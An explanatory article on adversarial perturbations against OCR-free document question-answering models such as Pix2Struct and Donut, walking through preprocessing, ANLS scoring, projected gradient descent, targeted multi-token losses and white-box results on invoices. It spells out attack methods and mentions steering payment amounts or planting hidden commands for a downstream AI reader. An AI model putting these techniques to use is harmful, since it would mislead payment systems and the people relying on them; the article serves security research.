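# Adversarial vulnerability of transformers that read text from images, such as Pix2Struct and Donut

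## How Pix2Struct and Donut read a page, and what an adversarial perturbation is

Pix2Struct and Donut are neural networks that take an image of a page, such as a scanned invoice, and a question in ordinary language, and produce a short text answer. Older systems use an optical character recognition (OCR) program to turn the image into machine-readable words, and a language model then looks for the answer among those words. Pix2Struct and Donut each go from pixels to answer inside one trained network, so researchers call them OCR-free document models.

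Like other neural networks that process images, Pix2Struct and Donut have a weakness that ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal. Someone who controls the image file can compute a change to its pixels, called an adversarial perturbation, that makes the model answer wrongly while a person still reads the page correctly. The change may be too faint to notice, or it may sit in one corner where a stamp or logo could be. Sometimes the attacker can choose which wrong answer the model gives. This matters most where software acts on the answer, for instance by paying an invoice, without anyone looking at the page.

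*OCR-free Document Understanding Transformer* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2021) introduced Donut, first as a preprint in November 2021 and then at a conference in 2022. *Pix2Struct* (Lee, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the model of the same name and first appeared as a preprint in October 2022. Both models are old and small by the standards of 2026, but later systems such as Qwen2.5-VL (a general vision-language model), MinerU2.5 (a document parser) and DeepSeek-OCR also take pixels as input and produce text. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, treats DeepSeek-OCR as a generative model that returns only a string to the user.

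### An invoice in Pix2Struct

An example input is an invoice on US letter paper, scanned at 200 dots per inch, which makes the image 1,700 pixels wide and 2,200 high. The invoice gives a total of $1,250.00 near the bottom, and the question is "What is the total amount due?"

Pix2Struct has no separate input for text, so the preprocessing software draws the question as a line of type in a header above the page. The model then receives the question as pixels, along with the rest of the page. The header makes the image a little taller, say 2,300 pixels in all.

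Pix2Struct then scales the image up or down, keeping its proportions, until it holds as many 16-by-16-pixel squares, called patches, as a preset limit allows. Many vision networks instead squeeze every picture into the same fixed shape, which distorts a tall page or a wide table. For document questions, the base model's limit is 4,096 patches, or about a million pixels. The invoice with its header has 3.9 million pixels, so it shrinks to roughly 52% of its width and height and becomes a grid of 55 columns and 74 rows, or 4,070 patches.

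A digit in 11-point type is about 21 pixels high in the scan and about 11 pixels high after the page is shrunk, so one patch can contain a whole digit and part of its neighbour. A 0 and a 9 in the total differ by a few dozen pixels at most.

The vision encoder turns each patch into a vector of 768 numbers and adds a code for the patch's row and column. The encoder is a transformer, a network whose layers let every element of a sequence draw on every other element. After twelve layers, the vectors are the visual tokens that the answer will depend on. The header's patches, which contain the question, are in the same sequence as the invoice's patches, so the vectors for patches around the total already depend on the question when they leave the encoder.

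A second twelve-layer transformer, the decoder, writes the answer one text token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, based on the visual tokens and the text it has written so far. It adds the highest-scoring token to the answer and uses it as input for the next step. If the model reads the page correctly, the tokens spell out the right answer, such as "$1,250.00". Unlike an OCR pipeline, the model never produces a transcript of the page that a later program could use to check the answer.

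Pix2Struct's base version has 282 million parameters, and its large version has 1.3 billion. Lee and colleagues pretrained both on 80 million screenshots of web pages, each paired with a simplified form of the page's HTML code. They hid half of the text in the selected part of each screenshot and trained the model to write out the code for that part, including the hidden words. This teaches the model to read visible text, as in OCR, and to guess hidden text from context. Before training on screenshots, the model had a short warm-up in which it copied out lines from books, rendered in random fonts and colours.

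To find out which of these ingredients mattered, they repeated a shorter version of the training, leaving out one ingredient each time. On questions about documents, the full recipe scored 67.8 out of 100. The score fell to 56.2 without the warm-up, 55.7 without the hidden text, and 12.2 without the screenshots. The drop without hidden text shows that part of the model's skill comes from practice at producing plausible words where the pixels show none. Lee and colleagues did not test whether this practice also makes the model easier to mislead. It could plausibly do so, or it could make the model harder to mislead, since context might help it correct a damaged digit.

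### The same invoice in Donut

Donut gets the page without a header. Its software scales every image to fit a canvas 2,560 pixels high and 1,920 wide, keeping the proportions, and pads the rest. Our invoice grows by about 13%, to 1,920 by 2,485 pixels, which leaves 75 rows of padding. The canvas holds 4.9 million pixels, nearly five times as many as Pix2Struct uses, and the 21-pixel digit ends up about 24 pixels high.

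Donut's encoder is a Swin Transformer, in which patches exchange information within small windows that shift from layer to layer. Between stages, the encoder merges neighbouring patches, so later vectors represent larger regions of the page. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so Donut computes the same visual tokens for a page whether somebody asks for the total or the supplier's address.

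Donut passes the question to its decoder as a text prompt between special markers, and the decoder continues the prompt with an answer. Kim and colleagues took this decoder from BART, an existing language model, and kept only its first four layers for speed. When they plotted which parts of an unfamiliar page the decoder used while writing, the regions with the relevant text stood out, although the model had not been trained to locate anything.

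This difference in where the question enters affects what an attacker can do, as do the details of resizing. Pintore, Pintor and colleagues (2025) therefore had to handle the two models separately when they attacked both in *Counterfeit Answers*.

Donut's pretraining task was simpler than Pix2Struct's. The model learned to write out all the text on a page in reading order, from top left to bottom right. Kim and colleagues used 11 million scanned English pages and 2 million synthetic ones, half a million each in Chinese, Japanese, Korean and English. The scans came without transcripts, so the team used the output of a commercial OCR engine as the correct answers, although Donut itself runs without OCR. The version that Pintore and colleagues attacked, which answers questions about documents, has 176 million parameters.

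### The DocVQA task and its score

The field's common test for such models is DocVQA (document visual question answering). The name refers to both the task of answering a question about a page image and the best-known dataset for it. Mathew, Karatzas and Jawahar (2020), in *DocVQA*, collected 50,000 questions on 12,767 page images from an archive of industry documents. The pages include letters, forms, tables and reports from tobacco, food, drug, fossil fuel and chemical companies, mostly from between 1960 and 2000. Remote workers wrote the questions and had to copy each answer verbatim from the page. A second worker then answered the same question without seeing the first answer, and the researchers reviewed the cases where no two answers matched. Most questions ask for details such as a date, a title, a name or an amount, and nearly all of the most frequent answers are numbers.

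Mathew and colleagues report two scores. Accuracy is the share of questions for which the output matches a reference answer exactly. Their main score, though, is average normalised Levenshtein similarity (ANLS), which gives credit for near misses. It comes from *Scene Text Visual Question Answering* (2019), a study of questions about text in photographs, and it rests on edit distance: the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other. For an output a and a reference answer b,

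d = (edit distance between a and b) / (length of the longer string)

score = 1 − d if d < 0.5, otherwise 0

If a question has several reference answers, the highest score counts. ANLS is the average over all questions and ranges from 0 to 1, though many papers multiply it by 100. *InfographicVQA* (2021) converts both strings to lower case before computing the score. Pintore and colleagues follow the original definition, except that they keep a similarity of exactly 0.5, which the original sets to zero.

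If the model answers "$1,259.00" for our invoice, one of nine characters is wrong, so d = 1/9 and the score is 0.89. Exact match counts this answer as a failure, which is the right judgment for a payment. An answer of "$9,250.00" would also score 0.89, though it is off by $8,000. The answer "1250", which is the right amount without the dollar sign, comma and cents, takes five edits, so d = 5/9 and the score is 0.

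Mathew and colleagues chose ANLS because no OCR engine is perfect, and they did not want a stray character to wipe out the score for an answer that the system had otherwise found correctly. The cut-off at one half also allows for misreadings: if half the characters are wrong, the system has probably picked the wrong piece of text rather than misread the right one. Both choices are sensible for accidental errors, but not for an attacker who wants to change one particular digit. In a test set of nine-character amounts, an attack that altered one digit in every answer would reduce a perfect model's accuracy from 100% to zero, but its ANLS only from 1 to 0.89.

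*Where is this coming from?* (2025) makes a more general criticism of ANLS, that surface similarity misses small changes that alter an answer's meaning and cannot distinguish an answer with a source on the page from an invented one. For long answers, ANLS scores are instead too low. *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (2026) compared ANLS with a judge's verdicts on paragraph-length answers from several recent models, including Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.5. ANLS stayed below 9 out of 100, while the judged scores ran from 37 to 92. ANLS is far more useful for one-line answers from an invoice, but an ANLS figure for an attack's effect still needs an exact-match figure beside it.

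On the DocVQA test set, people scored 98.1 out of 100 in ANLS and 94.36% in accuracy. Donut scored 67.5 in ANLS, and the base version of Pix2Struct scored 72.1. The best comparable system with a separate OCR step scored 84.7 at the time of Lee and colleagues' comparison. Both models therefore made many mistakes without being attacked, and any count of wrong answers under attack has to allow for the questions they already got wrong.

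### Adversarial perturbations

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) defines an adversarial example as an input that closely resembles an original but changes the model's output to suit the attacker. The perturbation is the difference between the two inputs. NIST classes using such an input as an evasion attack, meaning it happens after training and does not change the model. Two research groups independently found the basic method in 2013, and most work since has dealt with classifiers, networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of labels.

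Experiments require a numerical definition of "closely resembles". The usual choice is a budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the most that any pixel value may change. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 255 (full brightness), with three values per pixel in a colour image. A budget of 8 lets each value rise or fall by at most 8; some papers write the same budget as 8/255, or about 0.03. The limit applies to each value separately, so the attacker may change all the values at once. Our invoice has 3.7 million pixels, and therefore over 11 million values, and the attack gets its power from coordinating slight changes across them.

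In a patch attack, the attacker can change pixels strongly, but only inside one chosen region. The result is often visible, but that may not matter much on a business document, because pages carry stamps, watermarks and logos anyway. Pintore and colleagues envisage disguising patches this way.

Attacks also differ in their goal. A targeted attack aims for one particular output, such as "$9,250.00", while an untargeted attack aims for any wrong output. Researchers report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of cases in which the attack reaches its goal, but not all of them define the goal the same way. For attacks on a single question, Pintore and colleagues count a targeted attack as successful only if the output matches the attacker's string exactly, and an untargeted attack as successful if the output differs at all from the reference answer. The answer "$1,259.00" therefore counts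 as a full success for an untargeted attack, even though it lowers the model's ANLS by only 0.11.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients through it. Pintore and colleagues assume this, and also that the attacker knows the preprocessing and the exact wording of the question. In a black-box attack, the attacker has at most the model's outputs. NIST adds a gray-box category for everything in between, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights. White-box attacks assume a lot of knowledge and are mainly used to show the worst case, but the assumption is plausible for Pix2Struct and Donut because anyone can download their weights.

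### Projected gradient descent, two steps by hand

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argued for it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the benchmark attack for judging defences.

It borrows the machinery of training. During training, a loss L measures how little probability the model gives to the correct answer, and the gradient of L shows how to adjust the weights so that the loss falls. An attacker leaves the weights as they are and takes the gradient with respect to the pixels. For each pixel value this gives a number that is positive if a slightly brighter pixel would raise the loss and negative if a slightly darker one would. The attacker then moves every pixel in the harmful direction and repeats.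 For an image x, a question q and the correct answer y, the update is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, q, y)) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps and α is the step size. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient component, +1 or −1. Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. For a targeted attack, y becomes the answer the attacker wants, and the plus sign becomes a minus because the attacker now wants to lower the loss.

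In an untargeted attack with ε = 8 and α = 5, a pixel of slightly grey paper starts with a value of 250. ε allows values from 242 to 258, but no pixel can exceed 255, so the permitted range is 242 to 255.

Suppose the gradient at this pixel is −0.003 in the first step. Its sign is −1, so the pixel moves from 250 to 245. That is within the allowed range, so the projection changes nothing. Every other pixel takes its own step of 5 at the same time.

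In the second step, the attacker runs the altered image through the model and computes the gradient again. Suppose it is now −0.7, more than two hundred times as large as before. The sign is still −1, so the pixel again moves by 5, to 240. This is outside the range, so the projection returns it to 242. If the new gradient had been positive, the pixel would have gone back to 250.

The pixel ends up 8 levels darker than it began, which nobody would notice on paper. A white pixel, at 255, can only get darker, so on the blank parts of a clean page the attacker has half the usual range of possible changes. Pintore and colleagues print the update without the sign function, in which case a pixel with a large gradient would change more than one with a small gradient. A related method, the fast gradient sign method, requires less computation because it takes just one step of size ε.

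Mądry and colleagues tested how well PGD finds the worst image within the budget, using two sets of small pictures, one of handwritten digits and one of everyday objects. For five images from each set, they restarted the attack from 100,000 random points within the budget, and the final losses were close together, with no outliers. The loss at the points PGD found was also much higher than at a random point within the budget, so random noise of equal strength is a poor substitute for an attack. From these experiments, they conjectured that no other method relying on gradients alone would do much better, though the networks they tested chose among ten labels. When PGD fails against a model, there may still be a perturbation that this search, with this loss and this many steps, did not find.

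## What changes when the output is a sentence instead of a label

The networks that Mądry and colleagues attacked make one decision per picture. They compute a score, called a logit, for each label on a fixed list and return the label with the highest logit. An attacker has to change only that one decision, whether the goal is any wrong label or a particular one.

A model that writes text holds such a contest at every token. Pintore and colleagues write the probability of an answer y with T tokens, given an image x and a question q, as a product:

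P(y | x, q) = P(y₁ | x, q) × P(y₂ | y₁, x, q) × … × P(y_T | y₁, …, y_(T−1), x, q)

The model chooses each token of its answer from its whole vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 125 trillion possible three-token answers, compared with 16 labels in RVL-CDIP, a common dataset for page classification.

The same network can produce a label or a sentence. When Kim and colleagues tested Donut on RVL-CDIP, they had it write the class as text, with a token such as "memo" between an opening and a closing marker. Only the middle token is in doubt, so Donut works much like a classifier here.

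### Every token, or any one of them

Both models here use greedy decoding, which means they always write the highest-scoring token. Let zₜ be the logits at step t if the model has already written the first t − 1 tokens of an answer y. The model outputs exactly y if and only if yₜ has the highest logit in zₜ at every step. If y₁ has the highest logit at the first step, the decoder writes it, so the second step starts from the text that z₂ assumes. The same reasoning applies at each later step, through the token that ends the answer.

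An untargeted attacker only needs to make the model rank a wrong token highest at one step of the correct answer, while a targeted attacker needs a single altered image that makes the model rank the target's next token highest at every step.

The attacker may not need to change the model's output at some of those steps. Beerens and Higham (2023), in *Vulnerability Analysis of Transformer-based Optical Character Recognition to Adversarial Attacks*, attacked TrOCR, a transformer that transcribes one line of text at a time. They imperceptibly altered a handwritten line that TrOCR had read correctly as "A robot may not injure a human being", so that it read "now" for "not". The rest of the target sentence already matched the page. Similarly, an attacker who wants "$9,250.00" from an invoice for $1,250.00 only has to change the first digit, whereas one who wants "No Answer" has to make the model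 output every token despite what the page shows.

Conditioning on earlier tokens can help the attacker too. *GhostPrompt* (2026), which presents an attack on vision-language models, points out that once the model has written the start of the target text, ordinary next-token prediction tends to produce a fitting continuation. So it would be wrong to multiply the tokens' probabilities as if they were independent. For ten tokens at 90% each, that would give a 35% chance of the whole string, but the real chance could be much higher.

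*Seq2Sick* (2018), a study of attacks on text-to-text models, called such models intrinsically more robust than image classifiers because their inputs are discrete words and their output space is exponentially large. Document models also have a very large output space, but their inputs are pixels, which an attacker can adjust finely.

In *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) altered photographs to control the sentences written by Show-and-Tell, a captioning network. For each of 1,000 photographs, the target was a caption the network had written for a different photograph. The network produced the target caption word for word in 95.8% of cases. These were sentences it was already inclined to produce, so a target unlike anything in its training might be harder.

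In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues attacked only the image-classifying part of the captioner. They could make it choose any label, but at most 34.5% of the resulting captions contained a word related to that label. An attacker who wants a particular sentence has to compute gradients through the decoder as well.

A longer target needs a larger perturbation, though perhaps not much larger. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, made a speech recogniser transcribe recordings as phrases of their choice. The added noise was on average 31 decibels quieter than the recording, and each extra character in the target made the noise about 0.1 decibels louder.

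It is hard to define a wrong answer for an untargeted attack when a question can have several right ones. *Less Is More -- Until It Breaks* (2026) handles this by making a list of correct variants, such as "yes" and "Yeah", less likely and a list of wrong answers more likely. Pintore and colleagues' exact-match rule counts a change from "$1,250.00" to "1,250.00" as a successful attack, though it would do no harm to a payment. Carlini and Wagner similarly dismiss untargeted attacks on speech because one misspelled word in a transcript is of little use to anyone. A single wrong character can matter more on an invoice, where it may be a digit of the amount.

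### Two losses on a three-token target

To use PGD, the attacker needs one number that falls as the output approaches the target. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the loss that also trains these models. For a target y*, it is

L = − Σₜ log pₜ(y*ₜ)

where pₜ(y*ₜ) is the probability of the target's t-th token. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) averages this over the tokens and uses it as the standard attack against which to compare its own.

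At each step, the attacker gives the decoder the target's earlier tokens, regardless of what the model would have written. This is called teacher forcing, and Kim and colleagues trained Donut the same way. *Attention Hijacking* (2026) explains that attackers use it because calculating gradients through the model's own token-by-token output takes too much computation and the steps can't run in parallel. With greedy decoding, teacher forcing doesn't affect the final test of whether the attack worked, because the model writes the target exactly when each target token ranks first given the target's earlier tokens. During the search, however, the loss for the third token may be based on earlier tokens the model wouldn't write, because it still gets the first one wrong.

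Pintore and colleagues designed a second loss, which compares logits directly. For each token it is the highest logit minus the target's logit:

Lₜ = max_k zₜ[k] − zₜ[y*ₜ]

This is zero once the target leads, and the total loss is the average over all tokens.

Suppose the page shows "$1,250.00", the target is "$9,250.00", and the model splits the target into three tokens. The table uses invented logits. To keep the arithmetic short, it includes only the highest-scoring alternative to each token and omits the token that ends the answer.

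| Target token | Its logit | Strongest rival | Rival's logit | Cross-entropy | Token margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "$9" | 6 | "$1" | 8 | 2.13 | 2 |
| ",250" | 9 | ",259" | 8 | 0.31 | 0 |
| ".00" | 10 | ".08" | 7 | 0.05 | 0 |

For the first token, the probability is e⁶ / (e⁶ + e⁸) = 0.12, and −log 0.12 is 2.13. Cross-entropy totals 2.49, and the margin loss averages 0.67. The attacker's second and third tokens are already the most likely at their positions, but their cross-entropy isn't zero because their probabilities are below 1.

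The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to a target token's logit has size 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. For these three tokens the sizes are 0.88, 0.27 and 0.05, so about a quarter of the total comes from the two tokens that are already the most probable at their positions.

This can lead an attacker to choose the wrong change to the pixels. Suppose that some steps later "$9" is only 0.2 behind "$1", and the other two tokens are as before. One change would raise "$9" by 0.3 relative to "$1", which completes the attack. Another would raise ",250" by 1.5 relative to its rival, but the model would still answer "$1,250.00". The first change lowers cross-entropy by 0.15 and the second by 0.23, so an attacker guided by cross-entropy makes the second. An attacker guided by the margin loss would have no reason to make the second change, because it doesn't lower that loss.

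Carlini and Wagner describe the same effect in speech. If the target is "ABCD" and the recogniser already outputs "ABCX", an attack can still lower the cross-entropy loss by making the A more like an A. They switched to a margin loss and gave each character its own weight, because some are harder to force. The average noise then fell from 31 decibels below the recording to 38 decibels below it.

The new recordings were more fragile, though. They worked reliably only against greedy decoding and often failed to produce the exact target when the recogniser compared several candidate transcripts. A margin loss that stops as soon as the target is barely ahead also leaves no allowance for rounding or resizing. Chen and colleagues' version continues until the target leads by a preset amount.

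The margin loss isn't clearly better in general. Chen and colleagues got similar results with both losses. *Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning via Structured Output Learning* (2019) found that the choice between logits and log-probabilities can affect an attack's performance. Pintore and colleagues write that in early trials cross-entropy stopped improving before it reached the target on every model they considered. Yet in their main experiments they kept cross-entropy for Pix2Struct and used the margin loss only for Donut. They report no comparison of the two losses on the same model, so part of any difference between their Pix2Struct and Donut results could come from the loss.

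### Several questions about one page

A company that processes invoices will probably ask for the supplier and the due date as well as the total. For M questions about one page, Pintore and colleagues look for a single perturbation δ that minimises the sum of the losses:

minimise over δ: Σⱼ L( φ(x + δ), qⱼ, y*ⱼ ), for j = 1, …, M

Here φ is the model's preprocessing, and each question qⱼ has its own target y*ⱼ. The usual limits on δ still apply. For an untargeted attack, the attacker replaces the targets with the correct answers and maximises the sum.

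An attack on several questions counts as a success here only if it works on all of them. With five questions and three-token answers, a targeted attacker needs one perturbation that produces all fifteen chosen tokens. An untargeted attacker needs to change only one token in each answer, and it can be any of the three. Minimizing the summed loss doesn't guarantee success on every question, because the sum can fall a long way while one answer stays the same. The sum also has no term for questions the attacker left out, so their answers may or may not change.

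Donut uses one set of visual tokens for all five questions, but Pix2Struct adds a different header for each question, so the attacker has to work with five different images of the same page. A longer question can also shift the contents of the page. If a second line of type made the header 50 pixels taller, our invoice would become a grid of 54 columns and 75 rows instead of 55 and 74. A digit 1,400 pixels from the left edge of the scan would land about 13 pixels further left, most of a patch away from where the attacker expected it.

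Computing any of the losses here requires the exact wording of a question, so researchers have to test separately whether a perturbation still works with other wordings. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* tests this on photographs and video by computing each perturbation with one prompt and trying it with others.

### What else an attacker can reach

A program can have a rule for each of 16 labels, but if it receives text instead, it has to handle any string. Pintore and colleagues note that their method extends to payment amounts chosen by the attacker, or to hidden commands for another AI model that reads the answer, though they tested only harmless phrases such as "Retry".

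The output format is also a weak point. When Donut extracts data from a form, it writes a marker before and after each field, and software converts the result into a structured record. If the closing marker is missing, the software treats the field as lost. An attacker who changes that one token can therefore, in principle, delete a supplier's name from the record without changing any letters in the name.

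Free text can also contain information that is not on the page. In *Extracting Training Data from Document-Based VQA Models*, Pinto, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2024) took 4,654 question-and-page pairs from the training data, covered the answers with blank boxes, and asked the models the original questions. They used no adversarial perturbation. To separate memory from good guessing, they discounted any answer that a second model, trained without those examples, could also give. Donut gave 63 apparently memorised answers at its highest training resolution and 756 at its lowest. Both Donut and Pix2Struct gave some personal details that occurred only once in the training set.

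Preprocessing gives the attacker extra work. Image classifiers mostly share a few simple steps, but each document model has its own. The attacker changes the file, but the model receives the preprocessed version, φ(x + δ), so the gradient has to pass back through φ. Pintore and colleagues rebuilt the resizing and normalisation of both models so that gradients could pass through them. For Pix2Struct, they also had to exclude the header from the perturbation, because the model's own software draws it after the attacker submits the file. They then saved each altered page as an image and tested it on an unmodified copy of the model.

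One of these steps, normalisation, links distant parts of a page in Pix2Struct but not in Donut. Donut shifts and scales pixel values by constants from the ImageNet photo dataset. Pix2Struct subtracts each image's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so changing pixels in one part of a page can change the normalised values everywhere else.

If 90% of the pixels in our invoice without its header are white (255) and 10% are black (0), the mean is 229.5 and the standard deviation is 76.5. White becomes (255 − 229.5) / 76.5 = 0.33, and black becomes −3.00.

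Now the attacker darkens a blank square in one corner by 96 levels, from 255 to 159. The square is 255 pixels wide, or 15% of the page's width, as in Pintore and colleagues' patch attacks, and it covers 1.7% of the page. The mean falls to 227.8 and the standard deviation rises to 77.0. Everywhere else on the page, white normalizes to 0.35 and black to −2.96, so the attack changes the values of every patch that reaches the encoder.

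The shift is equivalent to lightening the white paper by about 1.5 levels and the black ink by about 3. It applies uniformly, so the attacker effectively controls only the brightness and contrast of the rest of the page. This is too little to turn a 1 into a 9, and the corner probably influences the answer far more through the encoder's attention. But an attacker who treated the mean and standard deviation as constants would compute slightly wrong gradients.

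### The linear argument and the size of the input

Why can changes of a few levels per pixel overturn an answer at all? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an explanation that needs only a linear score, s = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, where each pixel value xᵢ has a weight wᵢ. If each value may change by at most ε, the attacker adds ε where the weight is positive and subtracts ε where it is negative. The score then rises by

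ε × Σᵢ |wᵢ|

which is the most that any permitted change can achieve. With n values and an average absolute weight of m, this equals εmn. The limit on each pixel stays the same as the image grows, but the effect on the score adds up.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. If all n weights have absolute size m and each input value moves up or down by ε at random, the score typically moves by only εm√n. An attacker who chooses the direction of each change can therefore move the score √n times as far.

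| Model | Input | Pixels | Colour values (n) | √n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small page classifier | 240 × 240 | 57,600 | 172,800 | 416 |
| Pix2Struct, base | 4,096 patches of 16 × 16 | 1,048,576 | 3,145,728 | 1,774 |
| Donut | 2,560 × 1,920 | 4,915,200 | 14,745,600 | 3,840 |

The same reasoning shows why several tokens are harder to force than one. For small changes, each target token's lead over its rival is roughly a linear function of the pixel changes, with its own weights. Suppose an image has three pixel values, each of which can change by at most 1 (ε = 1), and the weights are (2, 1, −1) for one token and (−1, 2, 1) for another. An attacker who targets only one of the tokens can raise its lead by 4. But the best change for the first token, (+1, +1, −1), doesn't raise the second token's lead at all. A compromise, (+1, +1, 0), raises the leads by 3 and 1. Goodfellow and colleagues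 make the same point about classifiers, where one perturbation usually can't align with the weights of every class.

If the weights for T tokens were unrelated and of similar size, a perturbation that compromises between them would have roughly 1/√T of the effect on each token that a perturbation aimed at that token alone could have, or 58% for three tokens and 26% for fifteen. The tokens of one answer depend on neighbouring pixels, so their weights are probably related, which could help or hurt the attacker.

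There are good reasons to doubt this argument, which on its own implies that Donut is the weakest of the three models in the table. The score without an attack, Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, is also a sum over n values, so it can grow with the image just as the perturbation's effect does. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) raised this objection and found that handwritten digits behaved alike at 28 by 28 and 200 by 200 pixels. Weights also tend to be smaller in networks with more inputs. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proved that in many standard networks, before training, the sum of absolute gradients grows only with the square root of the input size. By that rule, Donut would be 2.2 times as vulnerable as Pix2Struct, rather than 4.7 times.

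Real networks are also not linear over the distances that matter for an attack. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced networks' outputs along straight lines from an image and found more bends in the direction of a one-step gradient attack than in random directions. The linear formula is therefore a rough estimate for a deep network, and the true effect may be larger or smaller.

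Experiments on input size give mixed results. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, attacked a range of classifiers on the same pictures shrunk to a series of resolutions. Attacks became easier as resolution rose. Targeted attacks needed only a little more distortion than untargeted ones, and the gap narrowed at higher resolutions. The researchers leave open whether geometry or network design is responsible. *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models* (2024) compared image encoders with inputs 224 and 336 pixels wide, attached to the same language model. PGD with a budget of 4/255 cut the caption score from 116 to 90 with the smaller input and from 119 to 19 with the larger one. At 16/255, the more robust input size depended on the task.

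By contrast, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, argue that the distribution of the images matters more than their size. They enlarged small images of digits by repeating each pixel as a block. A classifier that averages each block is exactly as robust on the enlarged image as on the original, however large the blocks are.

Donut enlarges our invoice by interpolating extra pixels, but the attacker can change only the 3.7 million in the scan, whichever model reads it. Pix2Struct condenses those to about a million, so the attacker has closer to four times than five times as many pixels to work with against Donut. Donut also receives each digit at about twice the height, which may give it more evidence for the right answer. The models differ in training, decoder depth and how they handle the question too, and Donut was harder to steer in Pintore and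 colleagues' experiments.

### Where the analysis runs out

Shafahi and colleagues prove that for some kinds of data no classifier can be safe from adversarial examples. One such case is a class of images spread evenly over all possible images, with pixel values from 0 to 1. If a classifier assigns no more than half of all possible images to that class, then at least 99.97% of the class is either already misclassified or within a Euclidean distance of 1 from an image that gets a different label. For an image the size of Donut's input, that distance averages less than a tenth of one brightness level per value. If we treat "the model writes the correct answer" as one class and "it writes anything else" as another, the theorem would seem to show that models that write text can't be safe from untargeted attacks either.

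But images drawn evenly from all possible images look like static, while an invoice is white paper with dark strokes. The guarantee weakens as a class becomes more concentrated. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real image classes occupy a share of the space that shrinks exponentially as resolution rises, which can make the guarantee meaningless. They did not test scanned pages, which are probably even more concentrated. Their theoretical argument that targeted attacks are only slightly harder than untargeted ones assumes that there aren't too many classes and that each takes up a reasonable share of the space, which may not hold when each class is one string among 125 trillion.

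Even a valid theorem of this kind would prove only that a harmful image exists near the original, and PGD might not find it. For a particular page, the attacker's chances depend on how far each correct token's score exceeds the scores of the alternatives, and how sharply that gap changes with the pixels. Both depend on the trained weights, so researchers can measure them only by running the trained model on real pages. They also have to test whether an altered page still works after saving and resizing.

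## White-box experiments on Pix2Struct and Donut

*Counterfeit Answers* (Pintore et al., December 2025) tests white-box attacks on Pix2Struct and Donut using 1,000 pages of real invoices. It assumes that the attacker creates or edits the invoice before anyone signs or encrypts the file. A digital signature doesn't prevent this, because it only confirms that nobody changed the page after signing. Pintore and colleagues also point out that AI agents can now start payments through schemes such as the Agent Payments Protocol, so a wrong answer about an invoice could directly cost someone money. The experiments test only the model's answers, not any resulting payments.

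### The invoices and the attack

The pages come from PFL-DocVQA, a dataset of 336,842 questions about 117,661 pages from 6,574 suppliers. *Privacy-Aware Document Visual Question Answering* (Tito, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the dataset for privacy research. Tito and colleagues labelled the fields on each invoice with a commercial extraction tool and checked the labels by hand. They then turned each field into a question using templates that a language model had rephrased for variety. Pintore and colleagues merged the dataset's two parts, one meant for training models and one for testing privacy attacks, and drew 1,000 pages with exactly five questions each.

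They used PGD to compute a separate perturbation for each page. After every step they rounded the image to whole brightness levels, so the attack couldn't rely on fractions of a level that would be lost in an image file. They tested the saved files on unmodified public models, so the results don't depend on their rebuilt preprocessing being perfect.

For targeted attacks, the researchers used five stock phrases in a fixed order: "No Answer", "Unclear", "Retry", "Try later" and "I won't tell you". An attack on one question aimed for "No Answer", an attack on two aimed for "No Answer" to one and "Unclear" to the other, and so on up to five. The table gives the settings and the results for one question.

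| Model | Area the attack could change | Budget (ε) | Step size | Steps | Success with one chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pix2Struct | Whole page | 8 | 2 | 20 | Nearly 100% |
| Pix2Struct | Corner patch | 96 | 24 | 25 | Nearly 100% |
| Donut | Whole page | 32 | 2 | 100 | Just under 80% |
| Donut | Corner patch | 96 | 24 | 100 | Under 20% |

The patch was a square in the bottom-right corner, with sides 15% as long as the page's shorter side.

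Pintore and colleagues' printed formula for the success rate contains an error. It counts the pages on which every attacked question gave the chosen answer, then divides by the number of attacked questions instead of the number of pages. With one question and 1,000 pages, the result could be as high as 1,000. The percentages they report only make sense if they divided by the number of pages.

### One chosen answer

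With access to Pix2Struct's weights, 20 gradient steps and a change of at most 8 levels per pixel value, the attack produced the exact phrase on nearly every invoice. Against Donut, it failed on about a fifth of the pages, even though each value could change by up to 32 levels. On 1,000 pages, the sampling error for a rate near 80% is about 2.5 percentage points either way, so chance doesn't explain the gap between the models.

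The attack must have caused almost all of these successes. The public models learned to answer questions from DocVQA, where workers copied the answers from the page, so neither model is likely to output "No Answer" without the attack.

The patch result for Pix2Struct is more surprising, since the attack could change only 1.7% of a letter-size page. On many invoices, a corner that small holds some margin and perhaps the end of a footer, while the supplier's name and the invoice number are usually near the top. So the patch probably worked in many cases without touching the text containing the answer. Pintore and colleagues don't report questions about text under the patch separately, so the number of such cases is unclear. The patch may sometimes have covered the invoice total, which is often at the bottom right.

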